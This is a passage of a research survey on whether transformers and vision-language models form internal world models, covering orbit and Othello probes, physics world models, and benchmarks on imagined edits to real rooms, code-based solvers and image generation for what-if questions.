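The results for the board game Othello complicate the earlier evidence that changing a network's internal representation of the board changed its moves to match. Vafa and colleagues' transformer chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. On the probe, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. A transformer of the same design not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was especially likely to confuse different boards that allow the same moves, so it seems to have learned as much about the board as it needed to find legal moves.

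When the new task was to say which player had more pieces, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. So the network's knowledge carries over to new tasks, even though the probe shows that it doesn't organise the positions strictly by board.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and the test used only five solar systems, so the result is weak evidence about language models in general and even weaker evidence about current ones.

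### Kepler and Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. Their transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so neighbouring intervals had unrelated representations at the start of training. After training, the network's representation matched the true coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. A network needs to represent the distance between two points accurately to calculate a force that depends on it.

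Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates. Small errors could then build up and send a planet into the sun, so they added random noise to the positions during training to prevent this. Given 100 past positions, the resulting network still learned Kepler's description, in which a planet follows an ellipse, rather than Newton's law. The size and shape of the ellipse could be read from the network's internal activity with an R² of 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force.

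The force appeared when they limited the network to the last two positions. One can see why from a standard approximation for the next position, where Δt is the time between positions:

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a_t\,\Delta t^2,\qquad a_t=-GM\,\frac{r_t}{\lVert r_t\rVert^3}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The rest is the acceleration due to gravity, so a network given only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to the force. The force could be read from this network with an R² of 0.999.

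This shows that a transformer can represent the force, so Vafa and colleagues' result isn't a limit on transformers in general. But the repair relies on every sun in Liu and colleagues' data having the same mass. If the masses differed, as they do in the original data, the model could calculate the planet's velocity from two positions, but it would need at least a third to calculate how strongly the sun was pulling the planet. The restriction to two positions that produces Newton's law therefore also removes the evidence needed for abduction.

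The network with the longer memory also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on familiar orbits would therefore favor the one that doesn't encode the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the network with the shorter memory would do better in unfamiliar situations. Even if a quantity can be read from a network, the network may not use it.

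IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, studied a transformer trained on a simpler system, an oscillator such as a weight on a spring. The institute reports that the transformer internally computes the matrix exponential, the standard mathematical tool for calculating an oscillator's later state from its present one. Two of the study's four criteria are causal, so the claim doesn't rest on correlations alone.

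Building in more physics helps too. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data, but its design already included Newton's laws of motion.

### Changing the physics

Several studies from 2026 test whether world models adapt when the physics changes. A model may fail to infer the new conditions, or it may predict the wrong motion even when it has the correct conditions. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) isolates the second problem by varying only gravity and giving the model its strength as an input.

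*PhysiCalWorld* (2026) addresses the first. Its model takes a short clip of an interaction and condenses it into a few lists of numbers, which guide its predictions. As in CoPhyNet, nobody labels the physical properties. In a task where an object's centre of mass varied, the model produced similar lists for nearby centres and very different ones for distant centres. This is a form of abduction without a program, although the lists don't have units that a user could read or edit.

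*Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) concludes that a learned world model doesn't respond to friction, although it had trained on the full range of friction. In a physics simulator, one measure of a robot's motion fell as friction rose, with a slope of −0.114. In the motion the model generated, the slope was −0.026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the model's 95% interval, from −0.123 to 0.076, also includes the simulator's slope, so the data are less decisive than the paper's conclusion.

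Another approach is to build general physical principles into the network without writing a program for the scene. *DreamSAC* (2026) does this with symmetries, which are changes that leave the laws of motion the same. It also has the model seek out interactions that expose its errors. In 3D simulations, it performed 22% to 163% better than earlier methods and adapted quickly to friction and gravity it hadn't encountered in training.

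Checking whether a model's predictions agree with each other cannot replace such tests. *FoLaSim* (2026) describes IMPLY, a method that infers physical properties from a model's imagined motion and compares them with real pushes. It found that a model can be highly consistent and still wrong. For instance, a model could apply the same incorrect friction to every altered version of a scene, and its answers would still agree.

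## Vision-language models and imagined changes to real scenes

Researchers now also ask general-purpose VLMs what-if questions about photographs and scans of real rooms. Most of these questions are about hypothetical edits, such as which object would be closest to the window if someone moved a chair. Nothing rolls or collides, so a model with a list of the objects could answer by editing the list, as in CLEVR_HYP. But a photograph doesn't include such a list, so the model first has to estimate where everything is.

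A wrong answer can therefore arise in two ways. The model may misjudge where things are in the picture, or it may fail to work out what the change does to them. One way to separate the two is to ask the same question twice, once with a description of the change and once with a picture of the result. The accuracy a model loses when it has to infer the result is its *imagination gap*:

$$\text{imagination gap}=\text{accuracy with the outcome shown}-\text{accuracy with the outcome imagined}$$

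### One edit in coordinates

*MindEdit-Bench* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of three phone photos of the same room. One question is how far from the sofa, and in which direction, the nightstand would be if someone moved it 3.5 m toward the camera. Each of the 16 options combines one of eight directions with a range of distances.

Suppose the sofa is 2 m in front of the camera and the nightstand is 4 m in front of it and 1.5 m to the right. (These numbers are invented, since the model sees only the photos.) Write each position as (sideways, depth) in metres:

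| | Sofa | Nightstand | Nightstand relative to the sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0, 2) | (1.5, 4) | (1.5, 2): away from the camera and to the right |
| After | (0, 2) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −1.5): toward the camera and to the right |

The centres end up about 2.1 m apart. The question is about the distance between the nearest surfaces, which is shorter, so the answer would be "toward the camera and to the right, about 1–2 m".

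The edit is one subtraction, but its result is right only if the starting depth is right. If a model places the nightstand 5 m away instead of 4, the same subtraction gives (1.5, 1.5), which is (1.5, −0.5) relative to the sofa. That position is 18 degrees off a line straight to the right. Each direction covers 45 degrees, so the model would wrongly answer "to the right" even though it applied the change correctly.

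Rotations are harder. Suppose someone swings the nightstand a quarter turn around a lamp at (0.5, 3), clockwise as seen from above. The nightstand starts at (1, 1) relative to the lamp. A clockwise quarter turn changes (x, y) into (y, −x), so it ends up at (1, −1) relative to the lamp, which is (1.5, 2) in the room and directly to the right of the sofa. The nightstand's old depth relative to the lamp determines its new sideways position, so any error in that depth becomes a sideways error.

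### The tests and their scores

*MindEdit-Bench* has 1,003 questions of six kinds, two of which involve changes. One is about an object's new position, as above. The other is about visibility. For example, the nightstand appears in the third photo but not in the first, and the model has to pick the move or rotation that would bring it into view. The other four kinds are about the room as it is, such as which two objects are closest together or how the camera moved between photos.

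A 3D scan of a room goes out of date as soon as someone rearranges the furniture, and scanning again takes time and special equipment. *Hypo3D* (Mao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the model an old scan and a sentence about what has changed. The benchmark has 14,885 questions about 7,727 changes in 700 rooms. Objects move, disappear, appear, replace one another, or change an attribute such as colour. One question asks whether anything blocks the direct path from a trash can's new location to the fire alarm. Each room comes with a statement such as "The desk is located to the left of the scene", which defines what "left" means. Answers are a word or short phrase and must match the stored answer exactly.

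*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Zhejiang University with 3,862 questions about 182 scanned rooms. Some questions are about the room as it is, and others are about the room after one object moves or disappears, or after the whole layout rotates.

*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of robots moving objects on tabletops to show the real outcomes of imagined changes. It takes one frame from before each move and one from after. The model receives the first frame and a description of the move, phrased as something that might happen, while the second frame shows what did happen. A second set of questions uses a simulator of household rooms, which can render the outcome of any edit.

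| Test | Best model without special training | People | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypo3D | GPT-4o: 45.5% | 91.0% | Not applicable (free answers) |
| MindEdit-Bench | Gemini-3.1-Pro: 34.6% | 87.9% | About 4–13%, depending on the task |
| SpaceCast-Bench | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 58.0% | 87.2% | 25.9% |
| FlowBench, real tabletops | GPT-6 Astra: 89.9% | 77.2% | 37.6% |
| FlowBench, simulated homes | GPT-6 Astra: 60.2% | 64.2% | 35.8% |

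On these figures, the best VLMs are far behind people, close to them or well ahead, depending on the test.

### Which changes are hard

The results for *MindEdit-Bench* fit the nightstand example. On questions about an object's new position, the 15 models averaged 7.4% accuracy when the answer was straight along the camera's line of sight, barely above the 6.7% expected from random guessing, and 18.0% when it was straight to the left or right. Accuracy was 24.3% for diagonal answers, which also involve depth. A preference for diagonal options could explain that figure, but not the gap between depth and sideways answers. A similar gap appeared when the models had to say how the camera had moved between two photos, with 29.4% accuracy for forward and backward and 39.0% for left and right. Yu and colleagues suggest that training on flat images makes positions within the image easier to learn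 than depth.

When the models chose a wrong direction, it was often next to the right one. They picked a neighbouring direction 1.7 times as often as random guessing would, and the opposite direction only 0.6 times as often. A moderate error in depth produces this kind of mistake.

Rotations were harder than straight moves in both kinds of editing question. Accuracy on questions about position was 13.5% for rotations and 21.8% for straight moves; on questions about visibility, it was 8.2% and 16.5%.

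For the strongest models, however, rotating the whole room was easier than moving one object. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered 67% of the questions about unchanged rooms in *SpaceCast-Bench*, 45.3% of those about a change to one object, and 69.4% of those about a rotated layout. This is probably because a rotation turns every direction by the same angle. If a lamp stands to the right of a bed, a clockwise quarter turn of the room puts it on the near side of the bed, however far apart they are. Moving only the lamp requires estimating distances. Most models trained specifically on spatial tasks, and some small general-purpose ones, found rotation harder than changes to one object. SenseNova-SI-1.2, a spatial model, scored 30.5% on changes to one object and 16.1% on rotated layouts, where random guessing gets 27.4%.

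*SpaceCast-Bench* includes questions about which other objects would move if someone moved a particular one, as a cup moves with the book it rests on. Qwen3.7-Plus named exactly the right objects 80.4% of the time, compared with 11.3% for guessing. The model is therefore much better at identifying what a change affects than at working out the new arrangement.

In *Hypo3D*, GPT-4o did worst on questions about moved objects, with 40.8% correct, and best on questions about added objects, with 50.6%. People showed the reverse pattern, with 95% for moved objects and 89% for added ones. Mao and colleagues think that people sometimes confused a new object with one already in the room. The general difficulty of questions about moved objects therefore does not fully explain GPT-4o's low score on them.

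### Misreading the scene or failing to change it

GPT-4o scored best on *Hypo3D* when given a picture of the room from above with every object labelled. Without the labels it scored 33.6%, slightly less than the 35.5% it scored from written captions alone. Much of its difficulty was therefore in recognising furniture from above.

Mao and colleagues measured how much the change itself lowers performance by taking 250 changes and asking the same question about the old room and the changed one. They then wrote another 250 cases in which the change did not affect the answer, such as a question about the colour of an object that someone has moved.

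| Model | Relevant change: without → with | Irrelevant change: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% → 33.0% | 57.0% → 52.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 37.0% → 31.5% | 56.5% → 51.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0% → 29.0% | 52.5% → 49.0% |
| LLaVA-3D 7B | 27.0% → 20.5% | 37.5% → 37.0% |

Mao and colleagues conclude from the middle column that these models lack the imagination the task requires. The right-hand column makes this less certain. For the first three models, a sentence they should have ignored lowered accuracy almost as much as one they had to use, so much of the drop may come from having an extra sentence in the prompt. The models also got more than 60% of the questions wrong before anything changed, so difficulty imagining the change accounts for only a small part of their failures.

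This experiment doesn't measure the imagination gap exactly, because the models never saw the changed room. *FlowBench* does show the outcome. These are the results for the real tabletops:

| Model | Outcome imagined | Outcome shown | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 89.9% | 93.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low reasoning | 85.3% | 90.3% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7% | 55.7% | 13.0 |
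| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning | 65.0% | 60.4% | −4.6 |

Astra's 3.1-point gap is a little under a third of its errors. To save money, Liu and colleagues tested Astra on half of the questions and Fable on a fifth, so the gaps are about 17 questions for Astra and 11 for Fable. Gaps this small could shift noticeably with a different sample.

A separate comparison supports the view that Astra's gap is real. On question types where some moves change the answer and others don't, Astra at maximum reasoning was 6.3 points less accurate when the move changed the answer. When Astra was shown the outcome, the difference was only 0.1 points. Astra therefore seems to answer some questions as if nothing had moved.

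Luna often misjudged distances even when it was shown the outcome, so its negative gap is uninformative and doesn't mean that it imagines better than it sees. The gap is uninformative for the same reason for all the commercial models in the simulated homes. At maximum reasoning, Astra scored 60.2% there when it had to imagine the outcome and 56.3% when it was shown the outcome. Many of these questions depend on distances across a room, and the pictures give little indication of scale. When asked which three of six objects would be closest to the moved one, Astra was right 95.4% of the time on the tabletops and 23.3% in the simulated homes. People's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 25.0%.

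To locate the problem another way, Li and colleagues added a written description of the original room's 3D layout to the pictures. This raised accuracy by an average of 30.7 points for the commercial models and 10.9 points for the open general-purpose models. The stronger models could therefore often work out the change once they knew where everything was. Written descriptions helped VLMs much less with questions about altered collisions in the earlier tests, but calculating a moved nightstand's new position takes only a subtraction.

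Models trained specifically on spatial tasks scored between 25.7% and 29.1% without the written layout, close to random guessing. Adding the layout lowered their accuracy by 3.3 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the specialized training had left these models less able to use information in an unfamiliar form.

### Controls against shortcuts

In the audit of CLEVRER, most counterfactual questions had the same answer as the question about the actual video. The newer benchmarks largely avoid this. The imagined change alters the answer to 73% of the questions about real tabletops in *FlowBench* and 89% of the questions about changed rooms in *SpaceCast-Bench*, so a model that ignores the change will do badly.

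But this creates a new shortcut. If the answer to a yes-or-no question nearly always differs after the change, a model can answer for the original picture and reverse the result. Partly for this reason, Liu and colleagues kept the answer the same in 27% of the tabletop questions. They also tested a simpler rule for questions about left and right, that an object ends up on the side it moved toward. This rule gives the correct answer in 105 of 193 cases, hardly better than chance. They also gave the questions to a language model without the pictures, and used the ones it answered correctly only when they ran out of others.

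Yu and colleagues rely more on the number of options. Each question about a new position has 14 to 16, so lucky guesses add little to the score. When they shuffled the order of the options for three models, overall accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, so the models weren't simply favouring certain letters. On the visibility questions, however, Qwen3-VL-8B chose "None of the above" 73.0% of the time and an earlier version of SenseNova chose it 95.1% of the time, though it was correct for only 14.2% of them. A model that chooses this option so often can get some questions right without considering any of the moves.

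Models may also have seen the test images during training. Yu and colleagues took new photos in 120 private rooms to prevent this, whereas the robot videos behind *FlowBench* are public. Exposure could have helped Astra and Fable on the real tabletops, but it can't explain why people also did worse in the simulated homes.

For *Hypo3D*, human reviewers discarded 91% of the questions that GPT-4o had drafted. They kept only those that required both the scene and the change, had a single answer, and couldn't be answered from general knowledge, such as the fact that a bed is larger than a pillow. In *SpaceCast-Bench*, most questions involve two groups of objects that never appear together in a photo, so the model has to combine several views.

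The stored answers can also be wrong. In *MindEdit-Bench*, software estimated the positions from the photos and computed the answers. Reviewers then rejected 169 of the 1,172 candidate questions as unclear and corrected the answers to 245 of the remaining 1,003. Without these corrections, a perfect model would have scored about 76%.

### Objects that the picture hides

The questions that Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected for *SceneFunRI* are about things hidden from view, like the cube behind the yellow box in the tabletop scene, and involve no change to the scene. The model sees a photo of a room and an instruction such as "Unplug the lamp on the side table", and has to draw a box around the place where the socket must be. All 855 targets lie within the frame, but other objects hide them completely. The model has to rely on what is in view and on general knowledge, such as where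 door handles usually are.

An answer counts as correct if the box contains the whole hidden object and covers less than a quarter of the picture. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, got 15.2% right and people got 66.4%.

The scoring makes the model's result hard to interpret. Most of the targets are small. If they were spread evenly over the pictures, a box covering just under a quarter of each picture would contain nearly a quarter of them, wherever it was placed. A model that draws small boxes and narrowly misses can therefore score lower than one that always draws a box this large. Telling Gemini to ignore everything visible raised its score to 25.0%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of unused reasoning ability, but Gemini may just have drawn larger boxes, since their corners were farther from those of the true boxes than before.

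The distance between corners is a fairer measure here because it doesn't reward large boxes. On a scale where 100 is the full width or height of the picture, the average distance was 28.7 for Gemini and 13.4 for people. People are clearly better at this task, though the first measure probably exaggerates the gap.

Adding general knowledge to the instructions, such as that sockets are often behind furniture, lowered Gemini's score to 5.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble turning a correct description of a place into the right coordinates. Gemini did better when asked to rule out the less likely half of the picture, then the less likely half of what remained, and so on. After four rounds, the remaining area was closer to the target than Gemini's direct answers. However, Gemini failed to stop at the right point and excluded areas it should have kept.

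### Why the benchmarks disagree

Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 34.6% on *MindEdit-Bench* and GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% on the real tabletops of *FlowBench*. Part of the difference comes from the number of options. One can correct for guessing by calculating how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score a model covers:

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

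Two models have scores on both tests, so their results can be compared directly. The *MindEdit-Bench* figures below are for questions about an object's new position, the kind most similar to those in *FlowBench*.

| Model | MindEdit-Bench, new positions | Corrected | FlowBench, real tabletops | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.8% | 10% | 42.7% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.3% | 9% | 44.4% | 11% |
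| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 36.9% | 32% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 89.9% | 84% |

The two Qwen models do slightly better than chance on both tests, so the apparent contradiction disappears for them. The best models still show a large difference between the tests, which has at least three possible causes.

First, the models belong to different generations. *MindEdit-Bench* appeared in July 2026 with scores for models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *FlowBench* followed in November with scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The *Hypo3D* scores are for GPT-4o and other models from 2024, so they provide little evidence of what current models can do.

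Second, the models had different opportunities to reason. The instructions in the main run of *MindEdit-Bench* allowed only a single-letter answer. When Yu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning instead, GPT-5.4 rose from 17.3% to 30.1% overall, and from 17.2% to 40.8% on the visibility questions. Gemini-3.1-Pro gained only 1.2 points, so the single-letter limit doesn't explain its low score.

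The third is the task. The descriptions of moves on the real tabletops give distances in centimetres left or right and up or down in the picture, but leave out any movement in depth. They also state the width of a visible object as a guide to scale. In *MindEdit-Bench*, objects also move toward and away from the camera, the direction models judge worst, and the model gets no guide to scale. Astra did much worse in the simulated homes, which are more like *MindEdit-Bench* in both respects.

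The human scores are not directly comparable either. For *MindEdit-Bench*, three trained annotators answered every question, and 87.9% is the accuracy of their majority vote rather than of one person. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. The annotators often agreed, so voting probably raised accuracy by less than that here.

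The 77.2% on the real tabletops is the accuracy of individual answers. Twelve volunteers, three of whom co-wrote *FlowBench*, gave 403 answers to 240 questions. They were more accurate when comparing objects (87.2%) than when judging distances in centimetres (71.3%), which two of them described as unnatural. Astra's lead was also largest on the distance questions. People gave only 120 answers in the simulated homes, so the uncertainty range for their 64.2% accuracy is 55% to 72%, and their lead over Astra there could be due to chance.

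People also made the mistake that the imagination gap is meant to detect. On the tabletops, they answered 84% of the questions correctly when the move left the answer unchanged, and 68.5% when it changed the answer. When asked whether the moved object would end up closer to the camera than another, they were right only 54% of the time if the answer changed. Every error was the correct answer for the original picture. Nobody tested people on the outcome pictures, so their imagination gap is unknown, but it may well be larger than Astra's.

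Astra's result therefore shows that a current VLM can imagine simple moves across a tabletop at least as well as volunteers looking at a single picture. *MindEdit-Bench* shows that models from earlier in 2026 failed at rotations and moves in depth that people can handle. Running Astra on *MindEdit-Bench*, with reasoning allowed, would show how much of the difference comes from the models rather than the task.

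### What training on simulated edits adds

The open models' weak results might reflect a limit of their design or just a lack of relevant training. Liu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-VL-8B on more than 300,000 questions about edits in simulated homes. They adjusted about 0.5% of its parameters and left the part that processes images unchanged.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Before training | After training |
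|---|---|---|
| Simulated homes, outcome imagined | 46.9% | 76.3% |
| Simulated homes, outcome shown | 50.4% | 73.9% |
| Real tabletops, outcome imagined | 42.7% | 59.6% |
| Real tabletops, outcome shown | 55.7% | 73.6% |

When the outcome had to be imagined, the model gained 29.5 points in the simulated homes and 16.9 points on real pictures, despite training on no real ones. The image-processing part stayed the same, so it must already have been extracting much of the necessary information. Two other open models gained 19.9 and 25.0 points on the real pictures. Lack of training on the task therefore explains a good part of the low scores, and a poor result from a model not trained on the task is weak evidence that models of its kind can't do it.

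The gap on real pictures, however, was 13 points before training and 14 after. The model became better at judging spatial relations in these pictures, but by about the same amount whether it saw the outcome of the move or had to imagine it. In the simulated homes, the gap reversed slightly. Liu and colleagues suspect that biases in the training data contributed to this. One candidate is the reversal shortcut, since the answer changes after the move in about three quarters of the simulated questions that allow a comparison.

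The gains on real pictures were also uneven. After training, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at identifying the three closest objects rose from 7.9%, about chance, to 58.0%, but its accuracy at counting the objects within a given distance fell from 38.2% to 29.5%. A model that had acquired a general ability to update a scene should have improved at both.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with data from scanned rooms. Training raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, from 34.0% to 65.7% on *SpaceCast-Bench*. The model gained 37 points on unchanged rooms, 48 on rotated layouts, and only 20 on changes to a single object. It gained an average of 4.6 points on six other benchmarks, one of which was CLEVRER, where it rose from 35.7% to 41.5%.

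Training on written reasoning worked less well than training on direct answers. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B on step-by-step explanations of the answer. It scored 57.4% in the simulated homes, 18.9 points below the version trained to answer directly. On real pictures it scored 47.8%, slightly below the 49.8% that the original model scored when asked to reason.

These experiments don't show whether more data could close the gap on real pictures. Liu and colleagues prepared 8,575 training questions from the robot videos but didn't train these models on them. If training on real moves reduced the gap, the main problem would be the difference between simulated and real scenes. A gap that stayed at 13 or 14 points would suggest that the models need a different way of working out the outcome.

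## Writing code or generating images to find the answer

Instead of working out a changed scene in words, a VLM can write a program that computes the result, or have an image generator draw the changed scene and then answer from the picture. The program calculates exactly, but it uses numbers read from the original picture, so any error in reading them carries over into the answer. The image generator works directly from the original picture, but nothing ensures that it draws the changed scene correctly.

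### Programs with tools made for the questions

Two systems from 2023, VisProg and ViperGPT, have a language model write a short program for each question about an image. The programs call vision networks through a fixed set of functions that people designed. That set can lack a function needed to answer a question, or define it badly. For example, VisProg looks for objects "behind" another one by cropping the image to the area above it, but an object can be higher in a picture without being farther away.

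Marsili, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API*, describe a system called VADAR that writes its own functions. GPT-4o does all the writing, in several roles:

1. In one role, it reads 15 questions without their answers and proposes functions that might help, such as one that checks whether one object is behind another.
2. In a second role, it writes each function in Python. The computer runs the function on placeholder inputs and returns any error message, and GPT-4o tries again, up to five times.
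3. In a third role, it writes a program for each question, using the finished functions.
4. The computer runs the program on the image. The most basic functions call vision networks that locate objects, estimate their distance from the camera, and name their colours and materials.

Some of the questions set an imaginary scale. If the chair at the front were 6 m tall, for example, how tall would the table be? An object's real height is proportional to its height in the picture times its distance from the camera. Suppose the chair is 300 pixels tall and 2 m away, and the table is 150 pixels tall and 3 m away. The table's height would be

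$$6\times\frac{150\times 3}{300\times 2}=4.5\text{ m}$$

If the depth network puts the table at 4 m instead, the same correct program returns 6 m.

Marsili and colleagues tested VADAR on 1,155 questions about CLEVR images and on Omni3D-Bench, their own set of 500 questions about photographs. For the last column, they replaced the vision networks with the true facts about each CLEVR scene:

| System | CLEVR | Omni3D-Bench | CLEVR with perfect vision |
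|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 58.4% | 42.9% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering directly | 58.9% | 32.2% | – |
| VisProg | 31.2% | 13.5% | 39.9% |
| ViperGPT | 26.2% | 26.7% | 42.6% |
| VADAR | 53.6% | 40.4% | 83.0% |

VADAR did much better than the earlier program writers, but GPT-4o scored slightly higher by answering directly, largely because VADAR's vision networks made mistakes. VADAR got 46.4% of the CLEVR questions wrong with its real vision networks and 17.0% wrong with perfect vision (last column), so perception accounts for nearly two thirds of its errors. The rest come from the programs, which often fail on questions that need five or more steps. Perfect vision helped VisProg and ViperGPT much less because most of their programs were wrong.

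NS-VQA got its near-perfect score on CLEVR with vision networks trained on CLEVR-style images. VADAR is meant to work on any picture, so it uses vision networks without that training, at some loss of accuracy. The VLMs in the table date from 2024, so these results are little evidence of how much writing code would help a current VLM.

A VLM can also fail to use information it has already extracted from an image. *3D Primitives are a Spatial Language for VLMs* (2026) reports that a VLM can rebuild a scene accurately in code but still get simple spatial questions about the same image wrong. The paper's remedy is to have the model write the code first and then refer to it when answering.

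### Editing the state while the program stays fixed

VADAR's programs use the image while they run, which mixes errors of vision with errors of logic. *Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) separates the two. A VLM lists the relevant facts in a "state" and writes a separate program that receives the state but not the image. The VLM can check the state by zooming in on the image or measuring its colours, and can correct the state without changing the program.

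One of their puzzles asks for the smallest number of pushes that will move a box to a goal. The player can push the box but not pull it. In the drawing below, `#` is a wall, `B` the box, `G` the goal and `P` the player:

```
######
#..#.#
#..B.#
#...G#
#...P#
######
```

The state has the box at (2,3), the goal at (3,4), the player at (4,4) and an inner wall at (1,3), with rows and columns counted from zero. Answering directly, the VLM misplaced the goal, missed the inner wall and gave an answer of two pushes. Pushing right and then down fails because the box, once pushed right, blocks the only way into the cell above it, where the player would have to stand to push down. The program searches all legal moves and finds a minimum of four pushes: left, down, right, right.

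One can test what would happen without the inner wall by deleting (1,3) from the state and running the same program again. The answer is then two, because the player can push the box down and then right. The program computes all the intermediate positions, which are unobserved states, without a picture of any of them.

Jin and colleagues tested this method on four sets of visual puzzles, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the VLM:

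| Puzzle set | Direct answer | Code only | Closer inspection only | Both | Both, with a separate state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 82.3% | 90.0% | 92.1% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| VisualPuzzles | 61.6% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| VisuLogic | 35.5% | 37.7% | 43.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% |
| PuzzleVQA | 85.2% | 89.5% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 93.3% |

On every set, letting the model examine the image more closely helped more than letting it run code. Separating the state from the program added between one and two points on three of the sets and six points on VisuLogic.

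The model could have scored highly by solving each puzzle in its own text and then writing a program that just returns the answer. To check, Jin and colleagues took saved programs for 200 questions from each of two sets. They changed each state in two ways, one that altered the correct answer and one that left it the same, and ran the programs again without the model. Independent reference programs computed the correct answers.

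| State | AlgoPuzzleVQA | PuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% |
| Changed, with a new correct answer | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| Changed, with the same correct answer | 100% | 98.5% |

Jin and colleagues chose only questions that the program had originally answered correctly, so the first row is not a finding. The second row shows that nearly all of these programs compute their answers from the state, because a program that always returned its original answer would score zero there.

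The test covers only part of what a question about a changed room requires. It uses puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi and grids of numbers, whose rules are known and whose complete state fits in a few lines. In a 3D scene, objects hide each other and the model has to estimate distances. The researchers also edited the state themselves, so the model never had to turn a phrase such as "if someone moved the chair" into an edit.

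Few errors remain once the state is correct. Of the 17 wrong answers after a change that mattered, nine were answer-mapping mistakes, in which the program computed the right value but returned the wrong multiple-choice option or none. The other eight were wrong or missing altogether.

Most errors arise before the model starts to search or calculate. Jin and colleagues sorted the 1,709 mistakes that DeepSeek made when answering directly, using language models for most of the labelling. Misreadings of the image were the largest group on three of the four puzzle sets, at 44% to 55% of mistakes. Vis2State corrected 76% of the mistakes in search and calculation, but only 55% of the misreadings and 51% of the mistakes in representing the puzzle or inferring its rules.

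### Drawing the outcome before answering

In *FlowBench*, which measured the imagination gap of VLMs, Liu and colleagues also tried generating images to find the answer. They used PSI-0.6, a single model that both answers questions and generates images. Given a picture and a description of a move, it first predicts the *optical flow*, which is how far and in which direction each point in the picture shifts. It then draws the resulting frame and uses it to answer the question.

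A flow prediction counts as correct if its error on the moving pixels is at most 40% of the true movement. If a chair should shift 50 pixels to the right, a prediction of 35 pixels is close enough. Training on simulated homes raised PSI-0.6's accuracy on this test from 52.1% to 61.7% and reduced its average direction error from 25 degrees to 9. The generated frames did not improve. Both before and after training, they were about one decibel closer to the true outcome than an unedited copy of the original picture, measured in the area that the move changes.

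Drawing the outcome first made the answers worse. PSI-0.6 answered 73.1% of the questions about simulated homes correctly when trained to answer directly, and 50.7% when it drew the outcome before answering. However, Liu and colleagues trained these two versions differently. The version trained to draw first scored 55.7% when it skipped the drawing and answered directly, so drawing lowered its accuracy by five points. The other 17 points of the gap between the two versions reflect the difference in training.

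The five-point loss came mainly from questions that depend on exact positions. Accuracy fell by 18.2 points on counting the objects near the moved one and by 10.6 on judging which object was closer, but it didn't change on questions about left and right. Coloured dots in the pictures mark the objects each question is about. In one generated frame, the dot on a garbage can had disappeared, so the question referred to a dot that was no longer there.

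More faithful drawings would help, but probably not enough. *Representing the Unseen* (2026) gave VLMs true pictures of the view they were supposed to imagine, which improved their overall accuracy, especially on questions about visibility and direction. But many errors remained, and accuracy stayed the same or even fell on questions about which object was farthest away. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) finds that generated views are most useful for questions about the result of an action, and that a few well-chosen views work better than many.

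*WorldMind* (2026) passes a world model's internal representation of the new view directly to the VLM, to avoid drawing the view as an image. When the view is drawn, the world model converts its representation to pixels, and the VLM then has to recover the layout from them.

### Images under altered laws

An image generator can answer what-if questions only if its output follows from the hypothetical change, even when the result looks nothing like its training pictures. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with altered laws of nature and society. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which has been fed every morning and so still expects food on the day the farmer kills it.

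Their benchmark has 1,092 scenarios with three prompts each. To take an invented example, the ordinary prompt might ask for an apple coming loose from a tree. A second prompt would say that gravity points upwards and that the apple rises into the sky. A third would state only the new law, so that the generator has to work out what happens to the apple. A VLM scores each image from 0 to 1. These are some of the scores from Gemini-3-Pro, one of two judges:

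| Image generator | Ordinary law | Altered law, outcome stated | Altered law, outcome not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| BAGEL, with written reasoning first | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
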